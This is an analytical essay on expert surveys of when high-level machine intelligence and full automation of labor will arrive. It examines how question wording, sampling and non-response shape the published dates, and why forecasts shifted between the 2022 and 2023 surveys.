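High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives in the year machines surpass people at the last remaining task. Suppose, with invented dates, that machines surpass people at laundry in 2033, mathematics in 2054 and surgery in 2060. HLMI then arrives in 2060, and it would still arrive in 2060 if machines surpassed people at mathematics in 2026. An early success brings the date forward only if that task would have been the last, or if the reason it came early also applies to the last task.

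Respondents don't seem to have based their HLMI dates on dates for individual tasks. The 2023 chart of milestones appears to run from earliest to latest, and it places solving a long-standing mathematics problem after HLMI. Taken literally, this means researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything, including mathematics, before a machine solved that problem. Mostly different people answered the two questions, though, and a machine could outperform mathematicians for a while without solving a famous problem. Still, the order makes it hard to say how much the HLMI date should have changed once the mathematics date turned out to be wrong.

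The AI Digest survey is a more direct test because the same people forecast both benchmarks and HLMI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group was right about HLMI.

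One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress toward HLMI. Benchmark problems tend to be tidy and to give quick feedback, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Much paid work is messier, and some of it, such as wiring a house, is also physical.

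The opposite argument also deserves weight. AI research uses mathematics and programming, so machines that are good at them might speed up work on everything else, including robots. On this view, the early results are evidence that the remaining tasks, such as surgery and laundry, will also come early. Someone who thinks progress in robotics depends mainly on slow physical trials will learn less from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The milestones that have come due give people on both sides some reason to move their HLMI dates earlier, but how far depends on how much they think AI can speed up robotics, and mathematics results cannot settle that.

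## Whether the answers are settled beliefs

Whether researchers had any view about HLMI before AI Impacts contacted them matters for reading 2047 either as a forecast or as a report of opinion. If they had none, they came up with their numbers only when asked.

Political scientists have questioned whether survey answers reflect settled beliefs since at least 1964, when Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Converse compared interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, it looked as if a small group held firm views and everyone else was answering at random. People who have never considered a matter will often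 produce an answer on the spot, and such answers are called "non-attitudes".

### Beliefs, leanings and improvised answers

A researcher who answers "20 years" in the survey may be reporting a settled belief, one they already held and would repeat next month. They may instead have had only a vague sense that HLMI is decades rather than centuries away, and put a number on it because the survey required one. Or they may have improvised the answer from the wording of the question and that week's news. Each of these possibilities would produce a different pattern in the data.

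| | Same person, asked again | Same question, reworded | Differences between groups or years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled belief | Nearly the same date | Nearly the same date | Hold under every wording |
| Loose disposition | A similar date | A different date | Keep their direction under every wording, but not their size |
| Improvised answer | Often a very different date | A date that follows cues in the question | Weak, or reversed by a new wording |

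Converse tested this by asking the same people again. The ESPAI doesn't, because it is a repeated cross-section that draws a new sample for each wave. Each respondent sees only one answer format, so the evidence comes from comparing random groups who saw different wordings. These comparisons show how much the wording changes the average answer, but not how many individuals would have answered differently.

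### Years or probabilities

In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, so a difference this large must come almost entirely from the format.

The raw answers that Adamczewski published show the same thing. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but among those who gave probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

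The effect already appeared in the first wave, in 2016. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that the median answer from researchers asked to name years was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the median from those asked for probabilities was 30%. Grace had also put most of the questions to members of the public through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and they too gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities. The effect therefore seems to come from how people in general handle dates and probabilities, and expertise in AI doesn't remove it.

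Asking for probabilities rather than years also changes answers about nearer, more concrete events. The median respondent who gave probabilities thought there was a 50% chance that fully automating the job of retail salesperson would be feasible by 2043. Only about 15% of those who named years gave 2043 or later as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with settled beliefs, but the answers aren't random. All the respondents who gave probabilities had to give one for 20 years ahead. Their median was 50% for retail salespeople, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. People answering without thought would not have separated the three so sharply.

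### Every task or every job

The order of those last two figures is odd. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet researchers put it 69 years later in 2023 and more than 60 years later in both earlier waves. In 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. The survey put the two questions to different random groups, so the contradiction is between the field's average answers, not within any one person's.

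Grace and colleagues suggest explanations other than unstable beliefs. Respondents may not think of the two milestones as closely connected. The gap could also come from the instruction to assume undisrupted science, which only the HLMI question includes, or from the list of jobs that respondents give dates for before they answer the FAOL question.

The instruction about disruption cannot explain much of the gap. In 2023, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Expected disruption could account for that difference by itself only if researchers thought there was a 93% chance of something derailing AI research within 20 years (30% × 7% is about 2%), and hardly anyone believes that.

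The list of jobs is a more promising explanation. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon, and then tried to think of a job even harder to automate, has difficulties in mind that the HLMI question doesn't bring up. On this account, researchers have a rough sense of how hard automation is, and the question affects which parts of it they draw on, as it would if they had a loose disposition rather than a settled belief. Respondents did more thinking before they gave the FAOL date, but that doesn't necessarily make it the more considered one, because the preliminary questions directed their thinking toward the hardest jobs.

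Some respondents may also have misread FAOL as a question about deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a professional review, makes this mistake, so a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire could too. If so, part of the gap would reflect real beliefs about a different event. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much of the 69-year gap each one explains.

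When Adamczewski plotted the probability each respondent's curve gives to FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, which looks like the opposite of non-attitudes. Some of this split probably comes from the two versions of the question, though it could also mean that researchers belong to two camps with firm and opposed views. The median person who named years reached a 90% chance at 100 years, while the median person who gave probabilities was only at 10% by 50 years.

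### How much thought lay behind the answers

Critics of the surveys explain all this by saying that the typical respondent has never thought the question through. They can cite the 2023 survey, in which only 7.6% of respondents said they had given the timing of HLMI "a great deal" of thought.

That figure probably understates how many people had a view. AI Impacts has published the answer options for a companion question, on the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. "A great deal" meant that the subject was a particular interest, and 10.3% chose it. The next option down, "a lot," meant that respondents had thought about the subject enough to have their own views. If they understood the timing question in the same way, more than 7.6% had views of their own.

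Other signs of haste are harder to explain away. Grace and colleagues estimate that the whole survey, which covered risks and policy as well as dates, took a median of 16 minutes. They also discarded answers from 206 people, about 7% of those who dated any milestone, because the probabilities they gave fell as the time span grew. For example, an event can't have a 40% chance of happening within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. These people either misunderstood the format or weren't paying attention. Most respondents avoided this mistake, but that took only a little care.

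*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, is often cited as evidence that experts are unfamiliar with the debate about advanced AI. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

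Not knowing a term from the safety literature is weak evidence that a researcher lacks a careful view about when HLMI will arrive. In the same survey, 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning, but that doesn't mean they had no views about machine learning. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some who didn't know the term may have come across the idea.

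Field's data are more useful partly because they come close to Converse's test. Participants rated nine statements, read a short article and then rated the statements again. One statement was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, is too far away to be worth worrying about. The articles, some of them alarming, changed the ratings very little. This is weak evidence that participants weren't simply making up their answers on the spot, because people can remember what they said a few minutes earlier, and only 87 participants, split among four articles, continued past the reading.

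The answers are related, but only loosely. People who thought that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI were less likely to call it too far away to worry about. The correlation was −0.31, so answers to one statement account for about a tenth of the variation in answers to the other. That link is stronger than random answers would produce, but weaker than settled and well-connected beliefs should produce.

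The largest wording effect in this literature was found among college graduates rather than AI researchers. For a 2023 report on forecasting existential risks, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked them how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual format. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

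An estimate that can shrink a millionfold because someone mentioned lightning is hard to call an opinion. But the experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it doesn't show which mattered. Grace gives other reasons to doubt that the result applies to the ESPAI. To her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1% and would have no reason to type 5%. And respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI, and who have presumably come across other unlikely disasters, gave similar or slightly higher risk estimates than everyone else. These are good replies about risk estimates. The known effects of wording on date estimates are much smaller, a factor of two between answer formats and about four between HLMI and FAOL.

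Critics have a strong case that most respondents hadn't worked out a date before taking the survey. They usually offer this as a reason to distrust the forecast, but it is at least as strong a reason to doubt that the survey measures opinion, since researchers can't have believed in a date they had never considered.

An intermediate possibility is that researchers have a solid sense of what machines still can't do but are bad at turning it into a number of years. Their opinion would then be real, and the wording of the question would affect only the conversion into years. If so, the dates should change with the wording, but comparisons between dates should mostly stay the same.

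### Comparisons that hold across wordings

The first three waves used both answer formats for both milestones, so this prediction can be tested. The table gives the raw medians from the 2016 and 2023 waves, as Grace and Adamczewski report them.

| What respondents estimated | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 90 | 70 |
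| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 3% | 10% |

The four rows give very different dates for when machines will overtake people, but all of them moved in the same direction. The dates also moved together over the shorter period from 2022 to 2023. HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48 years earlier, but the time remaining shrank by about 35% for both.

A survey with a large bias can measure change only if the bias stays the same, and there is some evidence that it did here. In 2016, respondents who were asked to name years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while those who were asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance over the same period. In 2023, the same two question formats produced a 50% chance and a 30% chance within 20 years. Researchers' estimate of the wait had halved, but the gap between the formats was still 20 percentage points.

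Some comparisons show inconsistent answers. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Whether researchers' timelines appear to have shortened or lengthened therefore depends on which wording is used. The early samples were small, so some of this may be chance.

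In all three waves, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America. The published comparison combines the two answer formats, but respondents were assigned a format at random, so each region had about the same mix and the format cannot have created the gap.

These results show that not everyone was answering at random, because random answers would not move together or differ by region in wave after wave. But they don't show that researchers had reasoned their way to a view, because people with no opinion of their own might all have picked up an earlier date from the same headlines, which would have moved the averages in much the same way. A more direct test would check whether the gap between answer formats is smaller among respondents who had thought a great deal about timing, as it should be if the critics are right.

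### Claims that depend on the wording

The year 2047 is the weakest evidence of a settled belief. The answer format that asks respondents to name years gives 2040, and the other gives 2057. The published date lies between them because the software assigned half the respondents to each format. If it had assigned most of them to name years, the published date would have been closer to 2040 without any change in their beliefs.

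Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable," but defends combining the wordings because readers need a usable result. Adamczewski adds that anyone who objects to combining HLMI with FAOL should, to be consistent, also object to combining the two answer formats. That is a fair point, and it applies to 2047 as much as to Adamczewski's pooled date. Either date can summarize the data, but presenting it as the year researchers believe HLMI will arrive is a mistake.

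Comparisons between milestones are reliable only if the questions took the same form. Respondents estimate when the job of AI researcher will be automated as part of a series of questions about occupations, and they estimate when AI will prove publishable theorems as a separate task. The survey's chart shows a later date for the job. Grace warned in 2017 that readers might take a similar chart to mean that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics, when the difference could come from asking about a job in one case and a task in the other.

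A statement about change needs only the same wording in both years, so it is accurate to say that researchers gave earlier dates for both HLMI and FAOL in 2023 than in 2022. A statement about the level of opinion can also be accurate if it is loose enough to be true under both answer formats. In 2023, at least half of the researchers who answered the HLMI question in each format gave answers that imply at least a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Anyone who repeats this has to mention that the question was about tasks, because the researchers who estimated the chance that machines could do every job by the same date gave a median of 2%.

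## Whose opinion the surveys measure

In headlines about the 2023 survey, "AI researchers" means people who published at one of six venues in 2022 and answered an email in October 2023. Whether their answers represent the opinion of the field depends on how similar their views are to those of researchers who never got the email or didn't answer it.

### From the field to a mailing list

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so survey teams build their own lists from publications. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from 2022 papers at the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 didn't work, leaving 18,459 people who could have received the invitation.

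The survey's sampling frame, the list of people eligible to take it, defines the field by recent publications. A doctoral student with a small part in one paper counts as much as a professor with twenty papers, and an eminent researcher who published at none of the six venues in 2022 is excluded. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey's list of venues leaves out the top ones for AI and ethics. She named two conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). The survey's questions cover misinformation, inequality and biased AI systems, the kinds of harm that researchers at these conferences study. Leaving these conferences out is hard to defend if the survey is meant to represent the field's view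 of AI's dangers.

The omission probably matters less for the HLMI date. Authors from the four venues that the team added in 2023 and authors from the original two gave dates only about three months apart. All six venues are mainly technical, so this comparison is a poor guide to what ethicists think. But if ethics researchers made up 5% of an enlarged sample and put HLMI 40 years later than everyone else (both figures are invented), including them would move a simple average by only two years.

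The list also misses engineers who don't publish, and it reaches staff at closed laboratories only if their employers let them publish. Some of these people expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Most of the staff also think that by then AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work. The ESPAI includes neither question, so these figures don't show how far laboratory staff differ from published authors. People who expect fast progress may also be more likely to take a job at such a company.

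Staff at AI laboratories can see systems that outsiders can't, and this difference in access may grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a survey of published authors will increasingly record the views of people who haven't seen the most capable systems.

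### Who answered the invitation

Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the 2023 survey. Of those, 492 left without answering anything. The other 2,778 answered at least one question, for a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. Grace and colleagues compare their response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in those surveys was 26%, but the analysis predicted only about 10% for invitation lists as long as theirs.

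A low response rate doesn't by itself make the results wrong. For a simple average, the error depends on two things:

error = share who didn't answer × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

When 85% of the people surveyed don't answer, the error is 8.5 years if nonrespondents would have put HLMI ten years later or earlier than respondents. If the two groups hold the same views, a 15% response rate causes no error.

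The team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. According to AI Impacts, people could see at most three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. The emails did include the organizers' names and affiliations, and links to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with no logo and with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. All of them got similar response rates, though Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment.

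Because the email was vague, recipients were less likely to expect questions about extinction than questions about dates. Anyone reading it could still tell that the survey was about AI's future, so a researcher who thinks such speculation is worthless had a reason to delete the email.

Payment gives people a reason to answer a survey even if the topic doesn't interest them. Grace and colleagues tested whether it raised the response rate by offering $50, or an equivalent charitable donation, to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders. In some countries the payment service allowed only donations, which may have made the offer less attractive there.

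In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if every dropout was a sceptic, there were too few to shift the results much. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public web pages and publication records to look up each person's gender, region, employer, citations and the year they started their PhD, guessing where the records were unclear.

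Respondents and non-respondents differed most in employment. The share who worked in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey therefore underrepresents company researchers, both because many are not on its list and because those who are on it are less likely to reply.

Mitchell's second objection was that junior researchers are probably overrepresented. Mitchell ignored an invitation, as with most emails from strangers that ask for more work, and suspects that other busy people do the same. The response rates support this, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and only about one in ten of them responded. It is less clear whether this affects the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between citations and HLMI forecasts, but they compared four groups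 of only 53 to 63 people. Because the groups were small and the answers varied widely, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten years.

Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Only about one person in ten in either group was a woman, so this figure is based on roughly 25 women in one sample and 60 in the other. The true ratio could be quite different. The women who responded expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad.

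Regional differences in response rates matter most for the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, so about 13% of them answered. In 2023, those who answered gave a date for HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The survey therefore underrepresents a group that expects HLMI sooner, which makes the published date somewhat too late.

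### How much reweighting moves the date

Pollsters correct for an underrepresented group by giving more weight to the members who did answer. The 2016 survey is a good test of how much this correction can matter, because the regional gap was especially wide that year. The mean horizon for HLMI was 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America.

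Suppose that the whole field belongs to one of these two groups, that 45% of it studied in Asia, and that this group answered at 84% of the overall rate. The 45% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In 2023, 39% of those who dated HLMI and gave a region had studied in Asia, and dividing by 0.84 gives about 46%. In the example, the Asian group's share of the sample is

0.45 × 0.84 = 0.378, or about 38%

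The average horizon in the field and in the sample would then be

field: 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 74 = 54.2 years

sample: 0.378 × 30 + 0.622 × 74 = 57.4 years

The survey would make the field look about three years more sceptical than it is. To correct this, an analyst would count each Asian-educated respondent as 1.19 people (0.45 divided by 0.378) and every other respondent as 0.88.

The three-year error is small compared with the 44-year gap between the two groups because it equals that gap multiplied by the change in the group's share, about seven percentage points. With the 11-year gap of 2023, the error would be about ten months. The example leaves out Europe and the rest of the world, and it averages years whereas the ESPAI averages probabilities, but neither simplification is likely to make the correction large.

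The same arithmetic limits the effect of the other differences. Women's share falls by only about three percentage points, so their dates would have to differ from men's by about 30 years to move the average by one year. Suppose a quarter of non-respondents work at companies, which would mean that about 15% of respondents do. If company researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, correcting for their low response rate would bring the average forward by less than a year.

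### What the checks leave open

Reweighting assumes that people who ignored the survey have similar views to people in the same group who answered it, which may be false. Some Asian-educated researchers, for example, might have ignored it because HLMI seemed too remote to bother with. Counting the more interested researchers who did answer 1.19 times would then make the sample less representative.

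The responses alone can't show what everyone invited to a survey thinks. Suppose 15% of them respond, and half of those respondents hold some view. The share of everyone invited who hold it could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no nonrespondents do, to 92.5%, if they all do. Few people would believe either extreme, but ruling them out requires a judgment about why people ignore surveys.

In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts goes beyond demographics and looks separately at respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because of strong feelings about AI risk. Their median probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Worried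 researchers may well have been more willing to take part, but that does not account for the 5% median.

The check is convincing about that claim, but it covers risk rather than dates. It also works by removing people who may be overrepresented, so it can't correct for people missing from the sample. A researcher who considers HLMI centuries away and the survey a waste of time would be absent from both the full sample and the group who had thought little about the subject. Some people also declined on principle, though the team thinks few did.

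*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That would make the HLMI date too early, while the regional shortfall makes it too late. The regional effect is small, and it is the only one of the two based on a measured response rate. The optimism effect could be larger, but nobody knows its size.

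Larger payments could help to measure non-response bias. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the results change. If the answers stayed the same as more reluctant people joined, that would be good evidence that the remaining non-respondents aren't very different. In the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter put the payments for the 2023 wave at about $138,000 and proposed inviting a random 4,000 people for, say, $100 each. If 35% of them accepted (an invented figure), the survey would cost about the same and have 1,400 respondents. Its sampling error would be about 40% larger, but a ten-year difference between respondents and non-respondents would cause an error of 6.5 years instead of 8.5. That would be worthwhile because sampling error is already small.

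### Groups defined in other ways

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) defined the field much more broadly. They started from 43,325 articles posted on the preprint site arXiv in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024, they emailed a random 99,516 of the articles' 165,226 authors, without offering payment, and analyzed 4,260 responses.

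This population differs from the ESPAI's. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI. In the sample, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Women made up 18% of the sample, against roughly one in ten of the people in the ESPAI's comparison.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace criticizes the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, citing a response rate of 4% against the ESPAI's 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The figures differ because 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, while about 4.3% ended up in the analysis. The ESPAI did better on both counts, with about 16% of all addresses leading to someone opening the survey and 13% to someone finishing it.

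Grace also points out that the other team doesn't appear to have reported any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. This is a serious weakness, although the team did send two reminders. The team also excluded a fifth of completed surveys, as Grace notes, apparently because respondents had to tick a consent box. Grace's complaint that the choice of population wasn't transparent is hard to sustain because the 2026 paper gives the categories, dates and numbers. O’Donovan and colleagues concede that people who wanted to answer their questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

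Even without these problems, the survey couldn't confirm or correct the 2047 date, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask respondents for a date. They object to treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future. On their closest question, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. They didn't define AGI. Someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree that it is inevitable.

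The same problem affects a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society behind one of the ESPAI's six venues. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of its respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, so the result doesn't show that respondents expect a long wait. A researcher could believe AGI needs a new idea and also expect someone to have it within five years.

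A February 2026 poll of 59 AI safety leaders at a summit on threats to humanity's survival did ask for a date. The figures cover only those who agreed to share their answers. The table compares their answer with the others.

| Group | When | People | Closest question to a date for human-level AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | When is there a 50% chance of HLMI? | 2047 |
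| Authors of AI-related preprints | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Is AGI inevitable? | 51% agree |
| AAAI survey respondents | 2025 | 475 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | When is there a 50% chance of AGI? | 2033 |

The safety leaders' date is 14 years earlier than the ESPAI's, but the two dates come from different questions. The poll defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Its wording nearly matches the ESPAI's definition of full automation of labor (FAOL), including the instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption. FAOL is therefore the closer match, and its published date is 2116.

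The poll asked people to name a year and reported the median answer, so the fairest comparison is with ESPAI respondents who did the same. Their median for FAOL in 2023 was 70 years, or 2093, 60 years later than the safety leaders' 2033. The latest date any of the 59 gave was 2045.

Some of that 60-year gap must come from the definitions, because FAOL requires machines to be able to do every job, while the poll allowed for almost a tenth of jobs that machines still couldn't do. The hardest jobs could take much longer than the rest, and several of the safety leaders said they had already given later dates because of physical work. Another part of the gap may come from the 28 months between the surveys, during which AI improved a great deal.

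The rest of the gap reflects who was polled. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to build a career around its dangers, so a gathering of safety leaders will include few of them. The poll can't show what AI researchers in general thought in February 2026, though it may describe its 59 respondents well. To find out how much of the gap comes from the choice of group, someone would have to ask both groups the same question in the same month.

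## What changed between surveys, and whether ChatGPT changed it

The ESPAI's date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Dates and horizons

The table gives the published 50% dates, with the horizon, or number of years from the survey to the date, beside each.

| Survey | HLMI date | HLMI horizon | FAOL date | FAOL horizon |
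|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

Grace and colleagues put the 2022 horizon for HLMI at 37 years, presumably because of rounding. Forecasts seem to have moved earlier again in the December 2024 wave, which AI Impacts summarizes in a title as "sooner than we thought," though the title doesn't specify how much sooner or for which milestones.

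Older surveys can't extend the series backwards. Different teams surveyed experts in 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, and AI Impacts had to treat several slightly different definitions of human-level AI as one to compare the twelve timing surveys listed on a page it first published in January 2015. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the team behind the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reworded or altered many of the questions. The 2019 result of 2060 therefore may not be comparable with the 2016 and 2022 figures, though it falls between them.

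Dates and horizons can tell different stories about the same answers, because

date = year of the survey + horizon

If researchers always answered "45 years," their forecast date for HLMI would be 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. A journalist could report each later date as growing pessimism, though nobody had changed their answer. If researchers instead always answered "2061," the number of years remaining would fall by one each year, and a journalist could report that HLMI was approaching faster than expected.

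In the actual surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, while the horizon, the number of years from the survey to that date, fell by seven. Six of those seven years were the time that passed between the surveys. On average, researchers answered as if they had a fixed date in mind. Neither a fixed date nor a habit of giving the same number of years explains their answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), because that horizon grew by 22 years over the same period.

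The 2023 change is much too large to fit either pattern. The HLMI horizon fell by 14 years in 14 months. At that rate it would have reached zero before the end of 2025, so the change is better described as a jump than as a trend.

Forecasters also have a reason to move their dates later even when they learn nothing new about AI. Each year that passes without HLMI rules out the possibility that it would arrive that year. In the 2023 aggregate, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived when 2027 ends, and nothing else has changed, the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%:

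new F(t) = [F(t) − 0.10] / 0.90

The new 50% date is the year when the old curve reached 55%, which is some years after 2047. This effect was small between 2022 and 2023, but it worked against the shift toward earlier dates.

Of the 18 individual tasks compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023. Some of those dates may be later because researchers repeated the 2016 horizon, even though that many years had already passed. For example, respondents in 2016 put laundry folding about six years away, in 2022. If respondents in 2023 had also said "six years", the date would have moved to 2029.

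### The fourteen months between the surveys

The 2022 survey closed on August 3, 2022, and the next one opened on October 5, 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety later published a statement on the risk of extinction. Both attracted many signatures and much press coverage. The US Senate held a hearing on AI regulation in July. Grace and colleagues also list President Biden's executive order on AI among that year's events, but the White House published it on October 30, six days after the survey closed, so only earlier discussion of it could have affected the answers.

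Grace and colleagues tested whether the shift could be chance using Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each. The trimming matters because some respondents answered "never," which the team recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. The test gave p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for FAOL, meaning that if researchers' views had not changed, differences at least this large would occur about once in 10,000 tries for HLMI and once in 190 for FAOL. The team ran the test only on respondents who named years. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't identify the cause.

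The evidence from narrower tasks is mixed. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. A fair coin tossed 32 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general shift. The size of the moves is better evidence. The average task moved 1.0 years earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18, although dividing 2.0 by the square root of 32 gives 0.35. Even with the larger figure, the average is nearly three standard errors from zero. But these calculations treat the tasks as independent, and they aren't, because each respondent dated four of them and everyone had seen the same news.

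Researchers seem to have shortened near and distant forecasts by roughly similar proportions, as they might if they had decided that AI in general was moving faster. The dates for tasks moved only one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL, but the tasks were much closer to begin with. If researchers in 2022 put a task eight years away, and its date moved one year earlier while 14 months passed, its horizon fell from 8 years to about 5.8, or 27%. The horizons for HLMI and FAOL fell by about 35%.

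Some press coverage attributed more change to that year than could have happened in it. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that the expected date for an AI-written bestseller fell from after 2050 to slightly before 2030, "perhaps due to excitement around chatbot progress in the last year." A 20-year fall in one task would by itself raise the standard deviation across the 32 tasks to about 3.5 years, well above the 2.0 that Grace and colleagues report. Much of the fall must therefore have happened before the 2022 survey, which predates ChatGPT.

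### Explanations for the shift

Researchers may have learned from what the new systems could do, been caught up in a general excitement, or followed colleagues they respect. It may also be that few people changed their minds and the 2023 survey reached different people. The data should look different depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | What should happen to the dates | What should happen to other answers |
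|---|---|---|
| Learning from evidence | They move most for tasks that the new systems do better | They change only where the evidence is relevant |
| A change of mood | They move for most tasks, including those that chatbots can't do, and may move back later | They become more hopeful or more fearful together |
| Copying prominent colleagues | They bunch around the dates those colleagues gave | They move toward those colleagues' views on risk |
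| A changed sample | They stay the same among people of the kind surveyed before | They differ wherever the new respondents differ |

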